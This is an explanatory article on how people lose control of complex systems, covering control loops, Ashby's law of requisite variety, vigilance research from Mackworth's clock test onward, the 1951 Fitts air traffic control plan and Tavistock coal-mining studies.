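# How People Lose Control of Complex Systems: Human Factors Research from the 1940s to Today

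## What controlling a complex system requires

Human factors research, or ergonomics, is the study of what people can and cannot do at work, and the design of equipment and jobs to suit those abilities and limits. Much of it began with military equipment in the 1940s. It spread to mines, factories, power stations and aircraft, and in the last decade to the AI systems that people are supposed to supervise. A worry common to all of this work is that the operator, the person responsible for running or supervising a system, may be unable to control it when control matters most.

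"Losing control" can describe a pilot who has forgotten how to land by hand or a factory whose machines run too fast for anyone to follow. These problems have different solutions, and telling them apart requires a few ideas about what control is.

### The control loop

A thermostat keeps an office at about 20°C by comparing a thermometer's reading with the setting and switching the heater on or off. The thermometer then measures the room again, and the new reading reflects the heater's effect. This repeated cycle of sensing a system's state, deciding what to do and acting on it is the control loop. Engineers treat it as the central concept of their discipline, according to FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the online companion to a textbook on feedback by Karl Åström and Richard Murray.

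A person can also close the control loop. In one common type of nuclear power plant, pumps send water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. If the normal supply stops and the backup pumps do not start automatically, the operator sees on the instruments that the water level is falling and works out that the supply has failed. The operator then starts the backup pumps by hand and watches whether the level recovers. These are the same steps the thermostat follows, but deciding what to do is much harder.

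A feedback loop corrects errors nobody predicted, but it can also make matters worse. If the thermometer lags behind the room, the heater keeps running after the room is warm enough, the room overheats, and the correction comes late as well. An operator who works from outdated readings can overshoot in the same way. Besides current readings, the operator needs a mental model of how the plant responds to each action. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby expressed this idea mathematically in 1970, arguing that a good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

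### Complex and sociotechnical systems

A system becomes complex when the behaviour of each part depends on what many other parts are doing, so that nobody can predict the whole by studying the parts one at a time. Size alone does not make a system complex, and a warehouse with ten thousand identical shelves is simple. The number of possible connections grows faster than the number of parts. Ten parts can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950.

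W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early writer on cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), used the example of a railway signalman in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The signalman could easily handle any one train, but several arrive at once, and what he does with one limits what he can do with the others. Systems managed by different people can also affect one another. Engineering X, a programme that the Royal Academy of Engineering co-founded, gives the example of the container ship *Ever Given*, which got stuck in the Suez Canal and severely disrupted just-in-time supply chains whose managers had no part in steering the ship.

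A sociotechnical system is people, their organisation and their technology, treated as one whole. The term came from the Tavistock Institute's studies of British coal mines. Eric Trist (1981), who took part in them, recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that he had proposed the idea in 1950, arguing that both economic performance and job satisfaction would depend on how well the people and the equipment fitted each other. His colleague Fred Emery wanted to reserve the term for organisations whose output depends directly on material equipment, but Baxter (2011), in *Socio-technical Systems*, observed that most systems now qualify and that writers still disagree about the definition. The Tavistock Institute's *Socio-Technical Systems* page lists supermarket self-checkouts and hospital wards among its examples.

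In studying control, looking at the whole system matters more than defining its exact border. *The Missing Variable* (2025) gives the example of a control room where an alert from an AI system directly triggers an operator's action. If that action goes badly, an investigator has to examine the operator, the alert and the organisation that put the two together, because the operator may have done exactly what the training required.

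### Being in control

Engineers usually define control as making some measurable output behave as desired. That definition works for a boiler, but less well for a hospital or an airline. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control more broadly as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably reach them. The goal can't be something that is certain to happen anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise. Winning the lottery doesn't count as control either, because a person can't reliably reach that goal.

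They give four conditions:

1. Whoever is in control can set goals, and can change them when circumstances change.
2. The control loop works: sensing, deciding and acting all function.
3. There is enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs the system. The technical name for this is requisite variety.
4. The goals of the parts agree well enough with the goals of the whole.

Their running example is a delivery company that wants parcels to arrive on time but leaves the steering to its drivers. The company can still be in control of deliveries, provided the drivers' goals match its own where they overlap. If snow closes a road, somebody must be able to drop the planned route and choose another. A company that insists on the old route may lose the delivery because it cannot change a minor goal.

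Control always belongs to somebody and concerns a particular goal. A pilot can hand moment-to-moment control of the aircraft's pitch to an autopilot and still control where the flight goes. Asking whether "humans" control an aircraft therefore makes little sense without saying which humans and which goal.

Some social theorists reject the idea of control. Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss at length, call it a fantasy and hold that outsiders can only disturb a social system, never command it. The reply is that these critics recommend watching how a system behaves and then shaping its conditions, which is very nearly a control loop. This reply seems right as far as it goes, since without some notion of control we could not distinguish institutions that can steer from those that cannot. But the broad definition has its own drawback, because it leaves the meaning of "attainable"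 and "reliably" to context. Two people who agree on every fact about a plant may still disagree about whether its operator was in control, if one expects success nine times in ten and the other expects it every time.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ashby made the third condition precise by imagining a game in which one player chooses a disturbance, a second player sees it and chooses a response, and a table gives the outcome of each pair. The second player tries to keep the outcome the same whatever the first player does. "Variety" here means the number of distinct possibilities.

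Assume that no single response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances, so that every disturbance needs its own answer. Then:

**number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses**

In words, only variety in the responses can reduce the variety in the outcomes. Ashby preferred to measure variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction. Writing V for the logarithm of each number:

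**V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)**

Suppose a plant can suffer 12 different faults and the operator has 4 possible responses for returning the pressure to normal. Each response can do this after only one of the faults, so 4 responses can deal with at most 4 faults. At best, 4 of the other 8 faults share a second outcome and the last 4 share a third, so even the most skilled operator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below 3 (12 ÷ 4). To guarantee normal pressure, the operator would need 12 responses.

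This is a theorem about how entries can fit in a table, and Ashby stressed that it does not depend on experiment, so no new device will overturn it. But it is easy to read too much into it. The three outcomes in the example might all be acceptable, just as a water bath that has to stay between 36°C and 37°C need not sit at one exact temperature. The starting assumption also often fails, since one response may work for several faults. If each of the 4 responses gave the same result for 3 faults, the minimum would fall to 12 ÷ (4 × 3), which is 1. A tortoise's shell is the extreme case, since it absorbs many kinds of blows and bites without the tortoise doing anything. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference entry, calls such passive protection buffering.

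Designers can therefore help an overmatched operator either by reducing the disturbances that get through or by adding responses. The added responses can come from a team as well as from a machine. Trist argued that training each member of a work group in several jobs greatly increased the range of responses available to the group.

An operator may not do everything they could do in principle. Chin and colleagues distinguish the variety a system possesses from the variety it actually uses. In a blizzard, a powerful heater is no better than a weak one if its owner never allows it to run at full power. If company rules forbid the plant operator from using two of the four responses, the minimum number of outcomes rises from 3 to 6.

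A regulator cannot counter variety faster than it can take it in and pass it on. Ashby illustrated this limit with an exercise in which a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a million bits of variety a day (one bit is a choice between two equally likely possibilities). The general has ten signallers, who can each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits a letter. Together they can send 576,000 bits a day, against the enemy's ten million. The general can therefore receive less than 6% of the information he would need for complete regulation, however skilled he is. He has to let subordinates handle most of the variety or regulate only what matters most.

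### The time condition

The right response is useless if it comes too late. For an operator to prevent harm, this must hold:

**time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm**

To keep control of a system, an operator has to notice a fault, find its cause and correct it before it does damage. If a tank overheats 30 minutes after its cooling fails, an operator who takes 5 minutes to notice, 12 to find the cause and 8 to reach the valve and open it has 5 minutes to spare. If the owner then fits a smaller tank that overheats in 20 minutes, the same operator, working just as fast, will be 5 minutes too late. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, warned early on about machines that outpace the people in charge of them.

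Nuclear regulators explicitly compare the time an operator has with the time an operator needs. A study published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used a computer model of a two-loop reactor to find the latest moment an operator could step in and still meet the safety criteria. One of its three cases was the loss of normal feedwater, where the operator has to start the backup pumps by hand. In all three, the time available exceeded the time needed. When an operator would not have enough time, the action has to be automatic. The American nuclear standard on the subject, according to GlobalSpec's catalogue summary, gives criteria for deciding whether an operator may take a safety action or whether it must be automatic.

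The physics of the plant determines how much time is available, and people determine how much time is needed, which is harder to calculate. For manual actions during a fire, NRC guidance calls for timed demonstrations in which staff carry out the steps as far as possible. Both times are uncertain, and an average margin of five minutes is inadequate if one shift in ten takes ten minutes longer than average. When the NRC asked for comments in 2009 on a draft about how far safety analyses could rely on manual actions, some commenters asked for more guidance on this uncertainty, and NRC staff revised the draft.

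### Four things that "declining control" can mean

With these ideas in hand, the complaint that people are losing control of their systems splits into four.

**Skills can fade without practice.** An operator who has not started the backup pumps by hand for years may get the steps wrong or forget that the procedure exists. In Ashby's terms, the operator has fewer responses than before, even though the control panel has not changed.

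**Knowledge of the current state can fade** while skill stays intact, partly because, as Ashby noticed, a good regulator that stops disturbances from reaching whatever it protects also stops information about them. People in a room with a perfect air conditioner and the blinds down cannot tell that the weather has turned hot, and passengers behind a good pilot cannot tell that the air is gusty. Ashby meant this as praise for the regulator, but when an autopilot is flying, the pilot knows as little about the gusts as the passengers do, unless the instruments show how hard the autopilot is working.

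**A system can become too hard for a person to control even if the person's ability has not changed.** It may run faster, as with the smaller tank, or face more kinds of disturbance, or have more connections than anyone can trace. In these cases, retraining the operator may do little good.

**Authority can move elsewhere.** The operator may know what is happening and what to do about it, but the decision now belongs to a supervisor, a distant head office or a computer that can block the command. This is a different sort of loss, because control may have passed to a person or system better placed to use it. It does harm when the knowledge needed to make the decision stays with the operator.

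One way to tell these problems apart is to imagine pausing an emergency and giving the operator a full briefing. If the operator still cannot carry out the right response, they lack skill. If the briefing was all they needed, they lacked knowledge of the system's current state. If they succeed only because of the pause, the system has become too fast for them. If they know what to do but must ask for permission, they lack authority. Real emergencies usually involve several of these problems, and the combination matters because each needs a different remedy. Practice drills do not fix a bad display, for example, and an operator who lacks authority will still lack it with a better one.

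### Safer on average, with weaker rescuers

The number of accidents depends on how often a system needs rescuing and how often the rescue fails. One can fall while the other rises, so none of this implies that accidents must become more common.

Suppose that operators of a machine once had to handle emergencies in 1,000 of every million operations, and that they failed in 1% of them, causing 10 accidents. New automation then handles 950 of those emergencies by itself. Operators face only the remaining 50, but they now fail in 10% of them, causing 5 accidents. The accident rate has halved even though operators are ten times as likely to fail in the emergencies they still handle. Their failure rate would have to reach 20% before the accident rate returned to its original level.

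Aviation seems to fit this pattern. Barry Strauch's review of incidents, as *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* summarises it, found the old problems of automation as real as ever in an industry that had become safer. But the same figures could arise even if operators' skills had not declined. Perhaps the 950 emergencies that the automation took over were easy ones, of which operators had failed in 5, and the remaining 50 were always hard ones, of which they also failed in 5. Operators would then fail in 10% of rescues today because they see only the hard cases, and they would have failed in 10% of those cases before. Accident statistics cannot separate the two explanations, so researchers have to give the same emergency to people who are in practice and people who are not, and compare how they cope.

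## Radar watches and air traffic control: the first warnings, 1940s to 1951

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter on the problems of tank crews, the Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory. Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that Mackworth wanted to find the best length for an operator's shift.

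Patrol records alone could not settle the matter, because nobody knew how many submarines the patrols had missed. Mackworth needed a task in which he controlled the signals, so he could compare the same person's performance early and late in a watch.

### The clock test

A six-inch pointer moved round a blank white face, jumping once every second. No more than one jump in a hundred was twice the usual distance, and the watcher had to press a key when this happened. The watcher sat alone, as a radar operator would, usually for two hours.

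People's accuracy fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes and then declined more slowly. This drop in the detection of rare signals over the course of a watch is called the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

Mackworth found the same thing with a simulated radar screen, and again with bursts of sound in which the rare signal was a longer burst. According to Broadbent's *Perception and Communication* (1958), the RAF heard the results, checked when during a watch its operators had detected submarines, and found a similarly rapid drop in detections. The records don't show how many submarines the operators missed, but there is no obvious reason why submarines should have been more common in the first half-hour of a watch.

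Individuals differed widely from the average. Those who made few mistakes at the start of the clock test declined little, while those who began badly got worse. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* describes a 1952 experiment in which one participant, Brian Shackel, showed no decline even after days without sleep.

### What helped and what did not

Rest worked. When two men took alternate half-hours, each came back to the clock at full efficiency, so whatever had declined recovered quickly.

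Feedback also kept performance up for the full two hours. After each double jump, a loudspeaker told the watcher whether he had caught or missed it. Benzedrine, an amphetamine, also prevented the decline, but dummy tablets did not. Performance held up better when the signal was easier to see, declining little with a bright radar echo but sharply with a dim one. D. C. Fraser asked people to spot an unusually large circle in a series. He found the usual decline when each circle stayed in view for one second and none when it stayed for more than two. People also did better when the experimenter sat in the room.

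The evidence on urging people to pay attention is more mixed. In one version of the test, Mackworth told watchers to be especially alert when a marker on a second display, supposedly an aircraft, entered a danger zone. Their performance declined just as fast as everyone else's. In another version, he telephoned after an hour and asked the watcher to do even better, and efficiency returned to its original level for about half an hour. The call may have helped by interrupting the monotony, and the appeal itself may have added little. Waiting for the telephone also lowered performance over the session as a whole.

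In 1956 Whittenburg, Ross and Andrews gave watchers a second key to press for every ordinary jump, which made them respond once a second for the whole session. Their detection of the double jumps still declined, so responding constantly was evidently not enough to prevent it.

### Missing a signal and declining to report it

A watcher who fails to press the key may have seen nothing, or may have seen something and doubted it. A count of missed signals cannot separate these cases, but signal detection theory offers a way to do so by also counting false alarms.

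The theory assumes that each look at the display gives the watcher some amount of evidence that a signal is there. The amount varies from look to look, even when the display does not, because both the equipment and the senses are noisy. Over many looks, the evidence from non-signals forms one bell curve, and the evidence from signals forms another that is further to the right but overlaps the first.

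**Sensitivity**, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. A larger d′ means signals are easier to tell from non-signals. The **criterion**, written c, is how much evidence the watcher needs before reporting a signal, measured from the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means the watcher is cautious about reporting signals.

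With zero at the midpoint, the signal curve is centred on d′/2 and the non-signal curve on −d′/2. A hit occurs when evidence from a signal exceeds c, and a false alarm when evidence from a non-signal does. This gives:

**hits = Φ(d′/2 − c)**

**false alarms = Φ(−d′/2 − c)**

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

A watcher with d′ = 2 and c = 0 has a hit rate of Φ(1), or 84 percent, and a false alarm rate of Φ(−1), or 16 percent. If the watcher becomes more cautious and c rises to 0.5, the hit rate falls to Φ(0.5), or 69 percent, and the false alarm rate falls to Φ(−1.5), or 7 percent, even though the watcher's ability to see signals, d′, has not changed.

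The same fall in hits could come about in other ways:

| State of the watcher | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch (d′ = 2, c = 0) | 84% | 16% |
| More cautious (d′ = 2, c = 0.5) | 69% | 7% |
| Less sensitive (d′ = 1, c = 0) | 69% | 31% |
| Attending only 82% of the time (d′ = 2, c = 0) | 69% | 13% |

False alarms fall when a watcher becomes more cautious and rise when the watcher becomes less sensitive. Inattention is harder to diagnose because someone who is looking away produces neither hits nor false alarms, so both rates drop together. A researcher who put a hit rate of 69 percent and a false-alarm rate of 13 percent into the formulas would get d′ = 1.6 and c = 0.3, and would wrongly conclude that the watcher had become both less sensitive and more cautious.

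### Sensitivity, caution or attention

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better displays help a watcher who cannot tell signals from non-signals, feedback can correct one who has become too cautious, and breaks help one whose mind has wandered.

Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about why watchers miss more signals as a watch goes on. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that watchers became more cautious about reporting signals, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor, using a clock whose hand occasionally paused, found that watchers became less sensitive to them. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of this research, and the prevailing view kept shifting for much of that time.

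In 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, concluded that caution almost always explained at least part of the decline and often all of it. Raja Parasuraman then concluded that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, as when a listener must notice that one tone is slightly louder than the tones before it. But in 1995 Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority of them.

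Thomson and colleagues disputed that conclusion in 2016. Most vigilance tasks produce very few false alarms, so the rate can hardly fall when the watcher becomes more cautious. Hits decrease while false alarms appear unchanged, and the formulas then show a loss of sensitivity that did not occur.

To test the idea, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged creatures, and mixed in words for other creatures as lures, which led to false alarms. A comparison of only the targets and lures showed that people had become more cautious but that their sensitivity had not changed. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the earlier literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree on that point.

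More recently, researchers have tried to measure lapses of attention directly. In 2021 Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani varied the strength of the signal and compared responses early and late in the task. Very strong signals help identify lapses because a cautious watcher will still report them, but an inattentive one will miss them. McCarley and Yamani found that sensitivity fell during the task, while caution and lapses increased. The following year, another team applied the method to a large existing data set and found that lapses accounted for what had looked like a loss of sensitivity.

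Klein and Feltmate conclude that low false-alarm rates or lapses can make sensitivity appear to fall when it has not, but that real losses should not be ruled out for every kind of watch. They do not expect a single explanation to cover all the data. Increased caution is the best established of the three changes, and support for lapses has grown.

The growing caution behind part of the decrement may be learning rather than failure. The psychologist Angus Craig proposed that people begin a watch expecting too many signals, then adjust how often they report one to match how often signals actually occur. His 1978 analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this. Such caution can still be dangerous in submarine hunting, where one missed blip may do far more harm than several false alarms.

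### From the clock to the control room

Few operators have a task as uneventful as watching a pointer, and critics have long doubted that Mackworth's result carries over to real work. *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance* (Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone, 1977) reports Elliott's objection that close simulations of radar and sonar searches never produced a decline like the one in the clock test.

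Their own experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration used a mock air traffic control console. Forty-eight male students watched 4, 8 or 16 simulated aircraft for two hours. Ten times in each half-hour, the altitude shown beside one aircraft changed to 999 for up to a minute, which stood for a malfunction the computer had not caught. The students missed one of the 1,920 signals.

They did take longer to respond when there were more aircraft to watch. Average detection time was 2.5 seconds with 4 aircraft, 3.7 with 8 and 7.6 with 16. Only the 16-aircraft group slowed down as the session went on. Its slowest responses became slower while its fastest did not change, which looks more like occasional lapses than a general dulling of the senses.

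Whether such delays matter depends on the time available. In earlier studies at the University of Illinois, the delay grew by only about a second over three hours, which the researchers judged unimportant for most systems. But Howell, Johnston and Goldstein found that with a crowded display and infrequent signals, average detection time rose from 8 to 22 seconds in 100 minutes. Two aircraft flying toward each other at 450 knots each would get 3.5 nautical miles closer in those extra 14 seconds.

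The vigilance decrement is real, but its size depends heavily on the task. A signal that stays on until the operator responds is much safer than one that disappears, and designers can often make signals stay on.

### The 1951 plan for air traffic control

Before the war, psychologists who worked on equipment had mostly selected and trained people to fit the machines. In *Psychological Research on Equipment Design*, Fitts (1947) set out the opposite aim of measuring what people can do and building the equipment to fit them. Paul Fitts headed the psychology branch of the US Army Air Forces' medical laboratory at Wright Field. His evidence included an interview with a pilot who described having a few seconds on an instrument approach to lower the landing gear and flaps, change the propeller pitch and talk on the radio while staying on the beam.

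In 1950 the Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning America's future air traffic control system, paid for a plan for research on the system's human factors. Fitts led a group of ten psychologists, who visited control centres, surveyed controllers and sent their drafts to more than 25 outside experts. They published the plan as *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951).

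Their first problem was function allocation, which means deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines. They set out four possible roles for people in the future system:

1. **Fully automatic control.** Machines run the traffic, and people only build and maintain the machines.
2. **Automatic control with a human monitor.** People watch for trouble and take over in an emergency.
3. **Semi-automatic control.** Machines do most of the work, but people routinely perform certain critical functions, such as planning and judgement.
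4. **Human control with machine assistance.** People make the decisions and give the instructions, with the help of better displays, computers and communication links.

To choose between them, the group compared the abilities of people with those of the machines of the day:

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
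| Recognising patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

These eleven entries became known as the Fitts list. Some rested on measurements, such as the finding that blindfolded, disoriented pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin correcting the aircraft once they could see their instruments. The group described other entries as little better than informed opinion, and warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do later. Several entries are now out of date. For example, machines can now store a great deal of information for years and find the relevant part of it.

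### Why machines should monitor people

The group had most doubts about the second role, the human monitor, and its reasons went well beyond boredom.

The argument began with Mackworth's point that people with little to do for long periods become inattentive and sometimes fall asleep. An alarm could wake the monitor when the equipment failed, but to make a sensible decision, a controller also needs to understand the current traffic and to have followed it for a short time beforehand. A sudden alarm does not provide this background, which is the equivalent of the briefing in the earlier test.

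Fitts and colleagues therefore wanted people to have active jobs. They argued that activity keeps people alert and aware of the situation, and helps them learn and stay proficient. In discussing training, they added that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill in manual control, and that one who routinely uses automatic landing equipment may lose the ability to land by hand. By 1951, they had thus described two of the four forms of declining control, fading skill and fading knowledge of the current state, and proposed the same cause for both.

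In the control centres, new boards for tracking flights hid the controller's work from the assistant sitting nearby, who could no longer help much or learn the job by watching. The group expected that the authorities might soon need special schools to teach what assistants had learned at work with the older boards.

The advice on authority was that the best-informed person should usually decide, close to where the information originates. Pilots should make decisions about their own flights because they know how much fuel is left and whether ice is forming, while ground controllers should plan the flow of traffic because they can see it over a wide area.

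To catch dangerous mistakes, however, the group recommended that "in general machines should monitor humans," which they knew reversed the usual idea. Machines are fallible, but they make fewer errors than people in a narrow, specified function. The railways had long ago left people to keep the trains moving and relied mainly on automatic equipment to prevent collisions. The group recommended the same division for air traffic control. Equipment should, for example, make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space.

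The clock test showed that a person with almost nothing to do misses rare signals, but it did not show that activity would prevent this. In the two-key experiment five years later, pressing a key for every jump did not prevent it. But pressing a key requires no understanding, whereas a controller directing traffic has to keep working out where the aircraft are. The group's claim is more plausible for that kind of activity, though the clock test could not settle it.

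In the foreword, Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the work, predicted that readers might question the view that people are extremely poor monitors, and said that research could settle the matter. The group stated without qualification in one chapter that safety should not rest primarily on people, but in its research programme it listed as a hypothesis the idea that people cannot efficiently monitor automatic equipment, and suggested testing it in power plants and at military lookout posts. The group also conceded that people already monitored electrical substations and might, in special cases, be more dependable at it than machines.

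### The list and its critics

The foreword also reported a warning from a reviewer, Thomas Gordon, that human engineering must not rely only on a "machine" model of behaviour, because what people do depends on much more than the information they receive. Nehemiah Jordan made a related criticism of the list in 1963. He argued that comparing people and machines item by item means describing people as if they were machines, and that people described this way will usually look like poor machines. He thought designers should ask how people and machines could complement each other.

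A second difficulty is that the tasks affect each other. If a machine takes over the routine tracking of aircraft, the controller no longer does the work that kept their picture of the traffic up to date, and so becomes worse at the judgement that the list assigned to people. The list describes abilities as fixed however the work is divided, but the surrounding chapter explains why they change.

A list of abilities also isn't enough to choose a design. Fitts and colleagues acknowledged that the best combination of people and machines depends partly on cost, but they left out the economics.

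De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They accept that it has drawn extensive criticism, but treat it as a scientific theory and argue that it meets six criteria for a good one, including plausibility and explanatory adequacy. This fairly explains why people still cite the list. But most of the criticism concerns its use as a design method, and it can be plausible and broadly correct without telling a designer what to do.

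### Why people got the monitoring job anyway

By 1977, Thackray and colleagues expected radar controllers to become mainly monitors, stepping in only when the computer failed to detect or correct a problem. This was close to the second role on the 1951 list, the one Fitts and colleagues had warned about. Similar changes were under way in factories and nuclear plants.

The list itself is part of the explanation. A designer who goes through it entry by entry will give the machine the routine work, the calculation and everything that needs speed. The person is left to wait for a situation that calls for improvisation or judgement. Using the list this way creates the job that its authors advised against.

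Designers also could not simply remove the person, because a machine that monitors people can enforce only the rules somebody thought to build into it, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Ashby's law implies the same limit, since an unforeseen disturbance may need a response that nobody programmed. The 1951 group valued people for their flexibility in such cases. It suggested, as informed opinion, that human switchboard operators could have kept some calls going in disasters that overwhelmed automatic telephone exchanges. But needing a person in an emergency does not justify having that person only watch the rest of the time. Designers often treated watching and handling emergencies as one job, an assumption that Lisanne Bainbridge used Mackworth's findings to challenge in 1983. A decade later, experiments on complacency tested how well people watch a machine that seldom fails.

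Using people as monitors also made financial sense. Keeping controllers busy with work that a computer could do adds to the wage bill every day and limits how much traffic the system can handle, whereas an inattentive monitor does no harm until the computer fails.

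## Coal mines, factories and fast machines: social research from 1951

The psychologists who planned America's air traffic control in 1951 worried about people with too little to do. That same year, Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Tavistock Institute, published *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*. The study described British coal miners who worked extremely hard but still could not keep their part of the pit running smoothly.

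Productivity in the newly nationalised mines was not keeping pace with mechanisation. Miners were leaving for factory work, and Trist recalled that absenteeism averaged 20 percent.

### What the longwall method split apart

Before mechanisation, two or three men typically worked a short stretch of coal by hand. They cut the coal, loaded it and propped up the roof themselves, and they usually chose their own workmates. If the roof became unsafe, the men who saw it decided what to do themselves, and they could slow down without holding up another crew. Trist and Bamforth called this responsible autonomy.

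The longwall method replaced these short faces with a single long one and divided the work among about forty men on three shifts. One shift undercut the coal and blasted it loose, another shovelled it onto a conveyor, and another moved the conveyor forward for the next cut. Each man had one task. According to the summary of the study in Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, no person or team could see the whole job any more, and the groups began fighting and blaming each other.

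A small problem on one shift now disrupted the shifts that followed. If the cutters left some coal uncut, the fillers found it hours later, when the cutters had gone home. The fillers then finished late, and the next shift could not move the conveyor on time. The miners still knew how to cut coal and hold up a roof, but those who discovered a problem could no longer reach those who had caused it. Only the supervisors could coordinate the shifts, and they could not see the whole face either.

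Bamforth had also found an alternative in the Haighmoor seam of a South Yorkshire pit where he used to work. The men there had revived the practices used when coal was mined by hand, with groups that exchanged jobs and shifts and needed little supervision. The regional coal board objected to any mention of this in the 1951 paper, so the published study concentrated on the method that was failing.

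### Two ways of running similar coal faces

The Tavistock researchers later found a fairer test in the Durham coalfield. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall panels in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and similar geology. Each panel had two 80-yard faces and had to complete its three-shift cycle every day.

On the "conventional" panel, 38 men belonged to 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. On the "composite" panel, 41 men worked as a single team, shared their pay equally, and rotated through tasks and shifts using a system they had worked out themselves.

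| | Conventional | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks each man worked at, on average | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Working time spent outside the normal cycle | 32% | Under 1% |
| Cycles running late at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Shifts lost to absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

The composite panel ran for 65 weeks before it failed to complete a cycle, while the conventional panel lasted 12 weeks and usually needed extra men to do so.

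Much of the difference came from extra work that the conventional groups created for each other. Cutters earned by the yard, so they lost nothing by leaving coal for the fillers to dig out. Fillers earned by the ton and cared little whether their roof supports got in the way of the men who moved the conveyor. Management paid whoever cleared up, so few people objected. This extra work took up 25 of the 32 percent in the table, and unavoidable interruptions took up the other 7.

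The pit's managers had recommended the conventional panel to the researchers as a normal, well-established operation. Over the years, the managers had come to accept its output as the natural level. A thermostat would fail in the same way if its setting drifted down with the temperature of the room, because it would never register that the room was cold.

Trist and colleagues warned that comparing one panel of each kind could show the direction of the effect but not its size, and they expected the best conventional faces to outproduce the worst composite ones. The composite team also had a different pay system, and its members had chosen each other, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of rotation, pay and self-selection.

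A second comparison, between two neighbouring composite panels in one pit, removed some of the doubt. Both had the same machinery and pay agreement, and their self-selected teams were equally qualified. Men on No. 1 Panel mostly kept to one job on one face, while those on No. 2 moved between jobs and faces. No. 2 consistently extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal. In the final months the coal grew thinner and the stone thicker, until each filler was handling 17.5 tons a shift. One-day absences doubled on No. 1 but hardly changed on No. 2.

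The teams caught up on delays differently. On No. 1, whichever shift inherited a delay tried to clear all of it before going home. The men on No. 2 knew from experience what each shift could manage, and they let a delay run over two or three shifts. They also changed jobs less when conditions became dangerous, and kept substitutes away from cutting and from places where the roof was bad. Because several men were trained for each job, they could choose when to rotate. This is better evidence for the value of shared skills than the first comparison, though it still comes from only two teams.

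### Designing the machinery and the jobs together

Engineers had usually designed the equipment first and then the jobs it seemed to require. The Durham results undermined this approach, because nearly the same equipment performed very differently under two ways of organising the work.

Sociotechnical designers concluded that the two sides should be designed together, a principle they called joint optimisation. The reasoning is easiest to follow with invented figures for the daily output of two machines:

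| | One task per worker | Self-managing group |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 100 tons | 120 tons |
| Machine B | 110 tons | 105 tons |

Engineers who take single-task jobs for granted will buy machine B, because with those jobs it produces 110 tons a day and the other machine produces 100. A personnel department that then looks for the best way to staff machine B will keep the single-task jobs, because machine B would produce only 105 tons with the jobs organized differently. Neither department can increase output alone, but the company could have produced 10 tons a day more by choosing the other machine and organizing the jobs differently.

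This happens only if the best organisation depends on the machine. If self-managing groups raised output by 20 tons with either machine, the two departments could work separately and still choose the best combination. The Durham study did not test whether the best organisation depends on the machine, because it varied the organisation and kept the machinery much the same. It showed that the same machinery can be used with more than one form of organisation. This is a weaker claim, but it was enough to contradict the coal board's view that self-managing groups could never work on a longwall.

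In 1976 Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, turned the approach into a set of design principles, which Mumford, in *Socio-Technical Design*, sets out. Several of them concern control directly:

- Designers should specify the essentials and leave the rest to the people doing the work.
- People should deal with a deviation as close as possible to where it starts.
- Information should go first to those who have to act on it.
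- A group should have more skills than an ordinary day requires.

The last of these is a practical version of Ashby's law. Mumford also distinguishes semi-autonomous groups, which have the authority to make decisions but may lack the information, from self-managing groups, which have both. A manager who wants a team to control its work needs to give it both.

### What became of self-managing groups

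The National Coal Board received the Durham results in 1958 and did not dispute them. But it was closing pits and negotiating a national pay agreement, and it did not want to disturb either. In the East Midlands, teams of 20 to 25 multi-skilled men had worked a continuous mining system successfully until the union negotiated special pay for those who operated the new equipment. The special pay broke up the teams, and the old system returned within a year or two.

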